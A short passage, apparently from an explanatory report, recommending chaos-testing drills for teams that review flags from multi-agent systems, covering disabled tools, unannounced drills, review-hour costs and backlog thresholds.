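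Reid and colleagues also recommend chaos testing for systems of several agents. Chaos testing means breaking parts of a system on purpose to see whether the rest can cope. A review team could do this in a drill by slowing its log viewer or switching off the software that discards familiar false alarms. A drill in which every tool works would miss failures like Facebook's in 2020, when reviewers lost access to their workplace.

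The company should announce the first drill so that people can learn the plan. It should run later ones without warning, at least for the on-call staff, because people who know the date will answer their phones unusually fast. The twofold drill takes about 64 hours of extra review, so a company could reasonably run it every few months and before each major release. If the backlog peaks well above the predicted 100 flags, the timestamps will show which step was late, and the company can change the plan or the size of its reserve before a real surge.
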